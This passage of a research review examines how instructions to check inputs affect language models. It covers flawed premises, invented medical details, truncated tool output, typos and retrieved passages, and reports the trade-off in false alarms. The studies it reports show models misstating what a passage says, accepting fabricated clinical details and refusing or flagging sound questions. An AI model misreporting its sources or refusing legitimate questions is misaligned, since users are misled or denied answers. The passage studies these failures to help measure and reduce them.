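A premise can also be unsupported without contradicting anything. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, studied questions that introduce a fact missing from the source. A model asked how many settlements the Normans controlled answers that the passage doesn't give the number, but when asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it answers 4,800.

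To isolate the cause, Madiraju attached one invented premise to each of a set of school-level word problems. Half of the premises gave a number the model could use in a calculation, and half were useless for the purpose. The source supported neither kind. In one problem, Jones has 14 items but the text gives no price:

- When the question was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information, so it couldn't determine the total.
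- When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42.

In the first case, the model identified that the price was missing. In the second, it used the price from the question without comment.

The table gives the results for premises about a person who appears in the problem, with 150 problems in each condition. "Flagged" means the reply states that the question can't be answered from the information given. "Answered" means the reply gives an answer anyway. A reply can do both.

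| Model | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Madiraju repeated the test with premises about someone who wasn't in the problem. Across both versions, a usable number lowered flagging by 8 to 30 points and raised answering by 9 to 37. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family but never disappeared.

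Madiraju raises a good objection to calling this a failure, which is that people often put assumptions into questions on purpose. Someone who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" probably wants the total at that price, which is $42. The question with the birthplace can't be answered whether or not the model accepts the birthplace, so a sensible person would also object more often in that case. None of the main prompts told the model to use only facts from the source, so the experiment can't show that models fail a check they were asked to do.

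In tests with text passages, models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before an invented premise that appeared only in the question. That claim about the passage is false, and a model can treat the question as a hypothetical without making it.

Madiraju also replaced one number partway through Gemma-4-E2B's reasoning with a wrong one that the model could have checked against the problem. The model flagged the bad number only 34% of the time. When the change came late in the reasoning, the model still reached the correct answer in 34.5% of cases, compared with 97.9% when the number was deleted instead. A missing number makes the model go back and work out the value instead of carrying on with a wrong one.

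Telling a model to look for missing information probably won't catch an invented price, because nothing seems to be missing once the question includes one. Telling it to use only numbers that appear in the source might work better. Madiraju recommends stating such a requirement in the prompt when a task depends on it, but leaves testing this to future work.

### A forced label that made things worse

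Madiraju tested one remedy, which required Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. Correct rejection of contradictory questions also fell, from 30% to 5%.

This result comes from one prompt on one small model, and Madiraju warns against concluding that instructions to verify fail in general. But the drop in accuracy on answerable questions resembles the 17-point drop on sound problems that Yang and Wang found in Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, when they offered it the "flawed" label. Three of the four models they retested this way solved fewer sound problems.

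The effect on flawed problems was the opposite. Rejection rose significantly in three of Yang and Wang's four models but almost disappeared in Gemma-4-E2B. The obvious explanation is model size. Gemma has 2 billion parameters and got nearly 40% of the answerable questions wrong even without the label, and a model that struggles to solve a problem will also struggle to tell whether the problem has a solution.

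The position of the label may also matter. Gemma had to choose a label before it responded, whereas Yang and Wang's models gave their status at the end of the reply, after working through the problem. Many contradictions, like the one in the price of the 240 cups, only appear during the calculation, so a model that has to classify the problem first is partly guessing. Running Madiraju's prompt with the label at the end would be an easy way to test this.

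### Do the strongest models still need the instruction?

On some problems, models don't need to be told to check the premises. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems without any warning, so a checking instruction could not have improved their scores. The ordinary prompt did give a small hint by allowing "cannot solve" as a status. Recognizing impossible problems is also a different skill from solving problems. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

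Recent models still miss flawed premises in other kinds of requests. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on requests for recommendations that rest on a flawed premise, found that 11 models detected the flaw unprompted only 52% of the time on average. Once they had detected it, most could locate it and choose a reasonable response. With damaged tables, models often found the error but repaired it badly, so detection seems to matter relatively more when the right response is to object than when it is to repair the data.

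The closest thing to a replication of Li and colleagues' benchmark on frontier models is *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers. It tested 16 models on turning questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, using 1,800 sound questions and a flawed version of each. The flaws include contradictions, missing conditions, ambiguous wording and requests that the database can't satisfy. For example, one question asks for the "person with id 5" in a database that has no table of persons, and a model may silently treat the person as an actor.

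The researchers tested three prompts. The first had no warning, the second warned that the question might contain errors, and the third stated that it contained flawed premises. They also used all three prompts on the questions with sound premises. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Flaws detected, no warning | Flaws detected, "may" | Flaws detected, "does" | Sound questions judged valid, "may" | Sound questions judged valid, "does" |
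|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 | 67.3 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 41.7 | 71.7 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 70.2 | 98.1 | 87.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2 | 70.6 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2 | 89.8 | 97.8 | 43.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5 | 72.3 | 96.8 | 66.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of all 16 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 93.1 | 82.6 | 32.1 |

Even Claude Opus 5.5, which detected the most flaws without a warning, missed half of them, though it had a perfect score on the mechanics problems. The kind of flaw probably explains much of the difference. A model can prove by calculation that a load is impossible because it would make a beam collapse, but an ambiguous question usually has a plausible reading, and users often want the model to guess it.

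The mild warning more than doubled average detection. It also led the models to judge 17% of the sound questions invalid, although they often wrote a query anyway. They produced SQL for 90% of the sound questions, compared with 99% without a warning.

Changing the prompt from saying that a question "may" have flaws to saying that it "does" brought a much worse trade-off. Detection rose by another 26 points, but the share of sound questions that the models judged invalid rose from 17% to 68%. The models wrote SQL for only 52% of the sound questions, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote it for almost none. This third prompt misled the models by stating that the sound questions had flaws. Believing it reflects the same uncritical trust in the input that makes models accept flawed questions.

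*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found a similar trade-off on factual questions. An instruction to point out false assumptions made a model dispute 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions.

The mild warning's wording accounts for only part of its benefit. Both warning prompts also required the model to mark the question as valid or invalid, while the prompt without a warning did not. Adding the mild warning therefore introduced both a warning and a forced label. Switching to the other warning kept the label and mainly changed the wording, so the collapse on sound questions is better evidence about wording than the initial gain is. Some of the original questions may also be ambiguous, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were fair objections.

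The models also reacted quite differently to the same wording. With the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flaw detection rate rose by 43 percentage points, and it still judged 99% of the sound questions valid. DeepSeek V3.2 detected more flaws than Gemini did, but it judged fewer than half of the sound questions valid. A warning that works well with one model may be unusable with another, so it should first be tested on sound questions with the intended model.

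## Do warnings help when documents, case notes or tool outputs contain errors?

A warning can help a lot when the model knows enough to recognise the error, such as a made-up disease in a patient's notes. It does little or nothing when neither the text nor the model's knowledge reveals the error. Telling a model to tidy up messy text before answering has often lowered accuracy, because the tidying also changed details the answer depended on.

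The person asking the question usually didn't write the documents, case notes or tool outputs, so they can't say which number was meant, as someone who wrote a contradictory word problem could. A doctor relying on a summary of a colleague's notes may never read the notes themselves, so the model's check may be the only one.

### Invented details in case notes

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a physical sign or scan finding, or a medical condition. A reply failed if it elaborated on that detail, for instance by interpreting a test that doesn't exist.

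Each model answered under three conditions: its ordinary settings, a prompt designed to reduce such failures, and temperature 0. This produced 5,400 replies, 300 per model in each condition. Medical Economics (2025) describes the prompt as a simple caution. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5.

| Model | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
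|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| The other five models, on average | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-5, in the later test | 65% | 7.67% |

The caution reduced the average rate at which the six models accepted the invented detail from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, but it still accepted the detail in nearly a quarter of cases. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, which suggests that going along with the notes was the models' most likely response rather than a random error.

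Without the prompt, GPT-5 failed more often than GPT-4o, but with it, GPT-5 failed much less often. o4-mini showed the same pattern on Li and colleagues' flawed mathematics problems, so GPT-5 may also have recognised many of the fabrications but accepted them until it was prompted to be cautious.

GPT-5 may instead have improved because the warning made it wary of anything unfamiliar. These figures can't rule that out, because every case contained an invented detail. Medicine has many real conditions that are rare and oddly named, and a model that ignored those too would score just as well. Running the same prompt on cases with a rare but real detail would settle the question.

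The scoring also counts a reply as a success if it doesn't mention the invented test, although Li and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. A doctor would probably want to know that the notes mention a test that doesn't exist, since the name could be a garbled version of a real one.

A model could also, in principle, recognise all of these inventions from its training. Suppose instead that a clerk types a potassium level of 4.1 when the laboratory reported 6.1. The typed value looks normal although the true one is dangerously high, so no warning will help the model find the error unless something else in the record points to it.

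### Tool output that leaves out what matters

Missing information causes the same difficulty in software. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant that searches an archive of 17,807 historical documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One of its tools finds documents by date but returns no more than 20. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but a search for that year printed "Found 20 document(s)" and listed them. The search had worked properly, but the agent saw only the printed text, which didn't mention the limit.

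Jeffries found four kinds of omission in the assistant's tools and wrote a fuller version of the output for each. For the 1920 search, Jeffries added that the output showed the first 20 of 4,772 documents and that the list was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered questions using either the original or the fuller output. The table shows how often their answers contained a claim that was false or unsupported by the evidence. Each figure is based on 120 answers.

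| What the original output left out | Unsupported claims, original output | Unsupported claims, fuller output |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only the first million characters of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The fuller text contains its own warning as well as added facts. In the million-character example, it includes an instruction not to tell the user that the word is absent from the document. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the facts.

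The last row shows that a label isn't always enough either. The user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number, which the fuller version labeled as a document number. Only 7 of the 120 answers correctly reported that the output contained no scan number. Mistaking a document number for a scan number is easy to overlook because nearly every document number in the archive is also the number of some unrelated scan. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction, since clearer wording didn't prevent the mistake.

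### Asking a stricter question without giving more evidence

Some systems use another model to check the agent's answer before the user sees it. Jeffries tested this with 46 false answers that agents had written after reading the original output. They came from the million-character and cut-off-list cases, and two models judged each one, for a total of 92 verdicts in each condition. The judges had to decide either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct. They saw either the tool output alone or the output together with the missing facts. These are the percentages of verdicts that accepted the false answer:

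| Question put to the judge | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking about correctness didn't help at all when the judge saw only the tool output. The judge could compare "the archive contains exactly 20 documents" only with the line "Found 20 document(s)", and the two agree. A stricter instruction can make a judge check this evidence more carefully, but it adds no information about the other 4,752 documents.

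The missing facts helped much more when the question also changed. A judge asked whether the tool output supports an answer can reasonably say yes, even when it has other information showing that the answer is false. So the 61% is partly explained by the question, which asked about support rather than truth.

The perfect score in the last cell shows that these models can reject false answers when they have facts that bear directly on each error. The set contained no true answers, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored 0%, and the result doesn't show how often these models would reject good answers.

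This helps explain why checking instructions work much better in some settings than in others. Errors such as a taxi fare of -1 or a row shifted sideways are visible in the table itself. Nothing in the notes shows that a disease is made up, but the model can compare it with what it learned in training. The model has neither kind of evidence for the capped search, so if it is told to look for errors there, it can only guess.

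A warning might still help an agent that can gather more evidence. An agent warned about search limits might notice that exactly 20 documents is a round number and search 1920 month by month. Repeating the original search would probably not help, because it would return the same 20 documents. Jeffries's agents received one tool result and had to answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed the limit and searched this way. The experiment also left out the real assistant's system prompt, which includes warnings aimed partly at these faults.

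Jeffries also wrote a checking instruction for a model that does have the evidence. It tells a coding agent to go through a program's tools one by one and compare the text each tool prints with what its code did. Codex and Claude Code each found both faults still in the archive's software, and together they reported twelve more. Running the same prompt on two widely used agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, also revealed faults, and a maintainer of OpenClaw accepted the fix. Jeffries knew about the archive's faults when writing the prompt and didn't compare it with a plainer request, so the results are promising but don't measure the instruction's effect.

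### Retrieved passages

Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the best matches into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The prompt often includes an instruction to answer only from these passages, which is nearly the opposite of an instruction to check them for errors.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how completely a model can follow instructions. The model it tested answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages, about six points more than with the unaltered passages that the search found. The prompt without passages had to be worded differently, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much the passages reduced accuracy. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. When the passages were true but off topic, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

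An instruction like this stops the model from using its own knowledge, which is its best means of checking a false passage. Adding "watch out for errors in the passages" would let the model catch contradictions between passages, but it still wouldn't be allowed to reject a false statement that nothing else in the prompt contradicts. Anyone who wants a model to question its sources probably has to relax the first instruction as well.

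*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) compared several instructions in a related situation, where a piece of evidence is withdrawn after the model has answered and the model must decide whether its answer still stands. The figures below are averages over models and four datasets for cases where the right answer hadn't changed.

| Instruction after the withdrawal | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, step-by-step reasoning |
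|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 68.6% |
| Verify the answer | 42.8% | 68.3% |
| Reassess the question independently | 43.7% | 68.7% |
| Use the evidence that remains | 45.2% | 70.4% |

Telling the model to verify its answer made almost no difference. Pointing it to the remaining evidence helped slightly more, perhaps because this instruction specified what to check the answer against. These small differences are uncertain because the runs without an instruction started from separately generated first answers. Letting the model reason step by step improved performance by about 27 points, far more than any of the instructions.

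Models can also do badly when checking is their only task. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models which of two versions of a medical guideline was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Ignoring or rewriting distracting text

Text can also mislead a model without being false. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems and found that accuracy dropped sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information recovered some of the lost accuracy. Later that year, researchers at Meta proposed a more thorough remedy, System 2 Attention, in which the model first rewrites its input to keep only the relevant parts and then answers from the rewritten version. This improved answers to questions that came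 with irrelevant sentences or the user's opinion.

Both studies used models that are now long out of date, but the idea of rewriting the input before reasoning has persisted. Newer experiments on typing errors and speech show how it can fail.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typing errors in different parts of the problems with irrelevant sentences. Errors in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points. Errors in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be chance. As with wrong cells in a table, only some of the errors affect the answer. Rewriting the whole text risks damaging the important parts to fix many errors that do no harm.

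### Correcting typing errors

In their main tests, Zhu and colleagues altered one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. Swapping letters reduced accuracy in mathematics more. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of clean school maths problems, 70.6% of those with replaced letters and 56.9% of those with swapped letters. Adding "um" and "you know" to the problems made hardly any difference.

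They then tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B: correcting the text with an ordinary spell-checker, alerting the model to the errors with a "noise-aware" prompt, and having the model repair the text before answering. Each set had 100 questions, so one point in the table is one question. The reading questions are yes-or-no questions about a short passage.

| | Reading, wrong letters | Reading, swapped letters | Maths, wrong letters | Maths, swapped letters |
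|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 83% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Damaged text, no remedy | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Spell-checker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Noise-aware prompt | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Model repairs the text first | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |

Scores were lower with the noise-aware prompt in all four sets. The drops of four to eight points could each be due to chance, but the 15-point drop probably isn't.

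Self-repair recovered half of the loss on mathematics problems with wrong letters, but it lowered the score on yes-or-no reading questions to 13%. Zhu and colleagues found that the model had rewritten parts of the passage that the question depended on. This may not fully explain the low score, because guessing without the passage would still get about half of the questions right. The score suggests that the model often stopped giving a usable yes or no, though the published results don't settle this.

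When a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did the rewriting, accuracy returned to its level on clean inputs for reading questions with wrong letters but didn't change on the other three sets.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to how models process misspelt words. A familiar word is often a single token, while a misspelling breaks into unfamiliar pieces. These pieces carry the wrong content and draw more of the model's attention, the weighting that determines how much each token influences the rest. In one experiment, copying the attention pattern from a run on clean text into a run on damaged text lowered accuracy further in three of four models. Correcting both the content and the attention recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models. A prompt that makes a model focus on the damaged words without correcting them might do similar harm, but the comparison is only suggestive because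 a prompt is much less precise than copying attention patterns.

Detection was again easier than repair. Zhu and colleagues built a program that looked for damaged words without seeing the clean text. It found them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time. Its repairs did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task, and significantly reduced it in one. A wrong repair can hide an error. If a program changes "paers" to "papers" instead of "pears" in a problem about fruit, it removes the misspelling that showed something was wrong.

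Errors in numbers do the most damage. Among mathematics problems that a model had previously solved, it got 77% wrong when the error fell on a number, compared with 33% when the error fell elsewhere. If 48 becomes 84, the result is still a valid number, and often nothing else in the problem shows what the original was. In those cases, no checking instruction can recover it, just as none could reveal the missing archive documents.

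This may also help explain why studies of reasoning models disagree. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) put typing errors into mathematics problems but left the numbers alone. When letters were replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard, Qwen3-8B lost 6.8 points with reasoning off and only 1.8 with it on. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-5.4, which lost 9.3 points on average from wrong letters without reasoning and 14.7 with it. Damaged numbers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4's largest loss with reasoning was on a task that involved choosing the natural continuation of a text. Both comparisons are small, with 164 problems in the first and 100 questions per task in the second.

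### Tidying up speech

People increasingly dictate their questions, and some dictation programs use a language model to rewrite the words before passing them on. Hu and colleagues tested how this affects the answers. They had a small model turn written questions into casual speech, with hesitations and false starts, and then cleaned up the result in several ways. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each version. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the original written question.

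| Version of the question | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Casual speech, no clean-up | -5.7 | -6.2 |
| Fillers such as "um" deleted | -6.2 | -6.7 |
| Wording tightened, same order | -6.6 | -6.3 |
| Compressed into concise textbook form | -26.3 | -14.4 |

Deleting the fillers recovered none of the lost accuracy, although adding fillers to a written question lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the rambling structure of speech, which remains after the fillers are gone. Tightening the wording didn't fix that structure either, and a different rewriting model gave much the same result on mathematics.

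Compression was by far the most damaging. It cut the average question from about 69 words to 26, fewer than the 41 in the written original, so it must often have removed more than the rambling. It also changed the meaning of some questions. The relative loss across all the tests was 24.1%, but 14.9% when counting only the questions that another model judged to have kept their meaning. More reasoning didn't make up for the lost information. On the mathematics problems, compression lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.0 points with reasoning off and 33.5 with it on.

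In these tests, another model or a simple program cleaned up the transcripts in a separate step, and nobody told the answering model that its input might contain errors. The transcripts were also simulated, so they lack the full range of mistakes that a real speech recogniser makes. Replacing a word with one that sounds like it is a common mistake, but it seems to be mostly harmless. Hu and colleagues found that up to three such substitutions per question changed accuracy by well under one percent overall, and Llama-3.3-70B also coped with them in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Correcting these errors would therefore improve accuracy by almost nothing, while every rewrite risks changing a word that was right.

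## How often do checking instructions spoil sound inputs, and when does that outweigh the gain?

A checking instruction can spoil almost none or almost all of a model's answers to sound questions, depending on its wording and the evidence available. The gain outweighs this loss only if faulty inputs are common enough, or if missing an error does much more harm than raising a false alarm. In the fullest test of questions with false presuppositions, most methods would do more good than harm only if more than a third of all questions were faulty, and the real share is probably far lower. For damaged tables, nobody has properly measured the loss.

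### The break-even rate

Let p be the share of inputs with an error that affects the answer. Let g be the number of percentage points by which the instruction raises accuracy on those inputs, and h the number of points by which it lowers accuracy on all the others. The net change in accuracy is

pg - (1 - p)h.

This is positive when p is greater than h / (g + h), which is the break-even rate.

A one-line instruction raised GPT-5.4's score on damaged tables by 9.1 points. The loss it causes on clean tables is unknown, so the losses in this table are assumptions.

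| Assumed loss on clean tables, in points | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 9.9% |
| 3 | 24.8% |
| 9.1 | 50% |

A one-point loss would mean about three more wrong answers on the 316 original tables, which would be hard to tell from chance. The gain is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 3.4 to 14.8 points. If the loss is one point, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 6% to 23%.

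Some experiments described earlier did measure both the gain and the harm. When Yang and Wang offered Opus 4.8 the "flawed" label, it rejected 21 more of the 30 impossible mechanics problems and solved 5 fewer of the 30 sound ones. The label therefore breaks even when 5 / 26, or 19%, of the problems are impossible.

In *PremiseSQL*, a mild warning that a question "may" contain errors raised detection of flawed questions by 35 points but lowered the share of sound questions for which the models wrote a query by 9, so the warning breaks even when about 20% of questions are flawed. Changing "may" to "does" raised detection by another 26 points but lowered the share of sound questions that got a query by another 38, so the stronger wording beats the milder one only if at least about 60% of questions are flawed. Both thresholds are probably too favourable to the warnings, because any query for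 a sound question counts as a success, even a wrong one.

### Better on faulty questions, worse on sound ones

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of this kind, on questions with and without false presuppositions. They used four benchmarks:

- **Cancer-Myth** has questions about cancer that a language model wrote and physicians checked. One faulty question asks about guide dogs for children who have lost their sight to retinoblastoma, an eye cancer.
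- **Syn-QA²** has questions built from the public database Wikidata, with faulty versions made by swapping names. One asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.
- **(QA)²** has real queries typed into a search engine.
- **CREPE** has questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The experiments covered Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four open models with about 8 billion parameters. In the plain condition, the prompt told the model to answer the question and didn't mention false presuppositions. The other conditions ranged from a checking instruction to multi-step procedures.

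Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies from 1 to 5. A reply to a faulty question scored 5 if it identified and explained the false presupposition and 1 if it ignored or repeated it. A reply to a sound question scored 5 if it answered without challenging anything and 1 if it claimed the question contained something false.

The table shows average scores for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth when the model had no documents to consult. The weighted score uses Wang and colleagues' estimate that 13% of questions are faulty.

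| Prompt or method | Faulty questions | Sound questions | Weighted score | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | |
| Prompt tuned on faulty and sound questions | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 12% |
| Instruction to look for errors first | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 53% |
| List the question's assumptions, then answer | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 37% |
| Yes-or-no check for false assumptions, then answer | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 60% |
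| Prompt tuned on faulty questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 | 47% |

Every method did better than plain answering on the faulty questions and worse on the sound ones. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in almost all settings, across all five models and four benchmarks.

The yes-or-no check did the most damage. With it, the model wrongly told the user that something was false in 94% of the sound questions. A false alarm is almost impossible to undo because a "yes" from the model triggers a second prompt, which states that the question contains at least one false assumption and asks for an explanation.

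When the model could search the web, the same check led it to object to only 1% of the sound questions, but it fully corrected only 28% of the faulty ones, about the same as plain answering. So the search results had mostly made the model less likely to object, without making it better at telling faulty questions from sound ones.

The third row is the closest to an ordinary checking instruction. It tells the model to "first identify if there are any errors or harmful information" in the question, to reject the question if there are, and otherwise to answer it. This is how Gemini 3 Flash did with that instruction on each benchmark, again without documents:

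| Benchmark | Faulty, plain | Faulty, instruction | Sound, plain | Sound, instruction | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 2.19 | 3.16 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 53% |
| Syn-QA² | 4.04 | 4.80 | 4.65 | 3.64 | 57% |
| (QA)² | 4.37 | 4.51 | 4.92 | 4.34 | about 80% |
| CREPE | 3.86 | 3.38 | 5.00 | 4.69 | none |

On CREPE, the instruction lowered both scores, so it would not be worth using however many of the questions were faulty. On (QA)², Gemini already corrected most of the false presuppositions without being told to, so the instruction could add little.

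The smaller models could do much worse. One procedure turns each question into a statement, extracts its assumptions and checks them. With this procedure, Llama 3 8B fully corrected 22% of the faulty questions in CREPE, up from 16%, but it also claimed to find something false in 70% of the sound ones, up from 2%.

### A prompt tuned on both kinds of question

The prompt in the second row did far less harm than the others. Wang and colleagues produced it by running GEPA, a program in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt using feedback on its results, on both faulty and sound questions. The prompt fully corrected half of the faulty questions, up from 29%, while 96% of the sound questions still got the top score. When they ran GEPA on faulty questions alone, the resulting prompt caught nearly all of them but spoiled most of the sound ones.

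Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method under their weighting. On Cancer-Myth, though, this prompt ties with plain answering when scores are averaged over all the evidence settings, and it would win if more than 13% of questions were faulty. On CREPE and Syn-QA², around 50% of questions would have to be faulty for it to break even. The contrast between the two tuned prompts is still good evidence that anyone writing a checking instruction should test it on sound inputs as well as faulty ones.

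Training needs the same balance. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on faulty cancer questions, the model rejected every sound cancer question in the test. The sound questions in its training data came from a different collection, so it may have learned to reject any question about cancer.

### Why models reject true presuppositions

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues took the extraction step away. They gave the models presuppositions that people had already written out and labelled, and asked for one word, "true" or "false". These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

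| Evidence | False ones rejected, cancer | True ones accepted, cancer | True ones accepted, Syn-QA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 32.8% | 74.0% |
| None, with reasoning | 98% | 21.6% | 71.7% |
| Four retrieved passages | 95% | 26.7% | 67.7% |
| Four passages, with reasoning | 96% | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Web search | 96% | 31.0% | 76.3% |
| Web search, with reasoning | 98% | 20.7% | 76.0% |

On cancer questions, Gemini came close to calling every presupposition false, and the open models mostly came closer. A checker that always answered "false" would catch every false presupposition but also reject every true one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't prove. Reasoning made Gemini stricter in every setting, perhaps because it gave the model more chances to find an exception.

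Some of the procedures treat a question as faulty if any one of its presuppositions fails the check, so sound questions with more presuppositions are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a model accepts 74% of true presuppositions and its mistakes are independent, a sound question with three presuppositions passes only 41% of the time.

The cancer figures probably overstate the problem. One of the researchers wrote out the true presuppositions by hand, assuming that a sound question contains only true ones. In one sound question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end her pregnancy, and her husband asks about surrogacy agencies. The researcher recorded the presupposition that ending a pregnancy is recommended as a treatment for breast cancer. That may be true of this patient's advice, but it is doubtful as a general statement. The fact-checking prompt doesn't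 include the original question, so a careful doctor might also have answered "false".

The complete procedure did better than this test suggests. When Gemini extracted and checked its own list of presuppositions without documents, 63% of its replies to sound cancer questions still got the top score. The Syn-QA² results are more reliable, because a fact such as who wrote a book doesn't depend on one patient's circumstances. Even with web search, Gemini rejected about a quarter of the true presuppositions in that dataset.

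False alarm rates varied a good deal between models in one test. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models checked 15 correct queries for a database of linked facts. DeepSeek-R1 70B called 47% of them defective and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, while o3-mini raised no false alarms. With so few queries, the differences weren't statistically significant.

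Showing a model worked examples may make it slightly less likely to change correct input. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 often flagged and rewrote correct sentences in clinical texts, and that giving it ten fixed examples reduced this only modestly.

### How common are faulty questions?

The 13% estimate comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues took messages that ended with a question mark and labelled them until they had 100 usable questions, of which about 13 had false presuppositions. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be from 8% to 21%.

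The labels are also uncertain. A second person agreed with the first on 85% of the questions, so they disagreed on 15%, which is more than the share found to be faulty. The researchers discarded questions they couldn't judge without specialist knowledge, and false presuppositions may be more common in those. Earlier work on natural questions estimated that 21% and 25% contained false presuppositions.

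Most of the methods would still do worse than plain answering on Cancer-Myth. The checking instruction breaks even at 53%, and the best multi-step procedure at 37%. A share of 25% would change the result only for the prompt tuned on both kinds of question, which would then beat plain answering.

The share of questions that contain false assumptions could be much higher in some fields. Wang and colleagues point out that people who ask about medicine or law often lack the knowledge to notice a false assumption, so a rate from general chats may be too low for cancer questions. A hospital that wanted to use these results would need to label false assumptions in a sample of its own patients' questions.

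### What the sound-question score leaves out

The score for sound questions measures whether the model refrained from correcting the user, not whether its answer was right, so a confident wrong answer gets 5. This gives plain answering a large advantage, because a model that never corrects the user gets a perfect score on this half of the test, as Gemini did on Cancer-Myth without documents.

So the weighted score doesn't really measure what Wang and colleagues call "overall QA performance". A checking instruction might also make a model more careful with its facts or distract it from the question, and the score wouldn't reflect either effect. Measuring the effect on correct answers would require grading the answers to the sound questions.

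The weighting also assumes that a point lost on a sound question matters as much as a point gained on a faulty one. That is hard to defend, because the scale gives the same score to failures that differ in seriousness. A reply that answers a sound question but consists mostly of needless doubts gets 2, although it only wastes the reader's time. A reply to a faulty question that fails to say clearly that the claim is false also gets 2, and it may leave a patient believing something dangerous.

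The trade-off doesn't depend on these choices. A reply that scores 1 on a sound question either tells the user that something true is false or refuses to answer on that basis. Several methods often produced such replies.

### False alarms in tables

Models raise many false alarms when they check tables, even though tables should make false alarms less likely. A model can compare a suspect value with the rest of its column, which is better evidence of an error than most questions provide.

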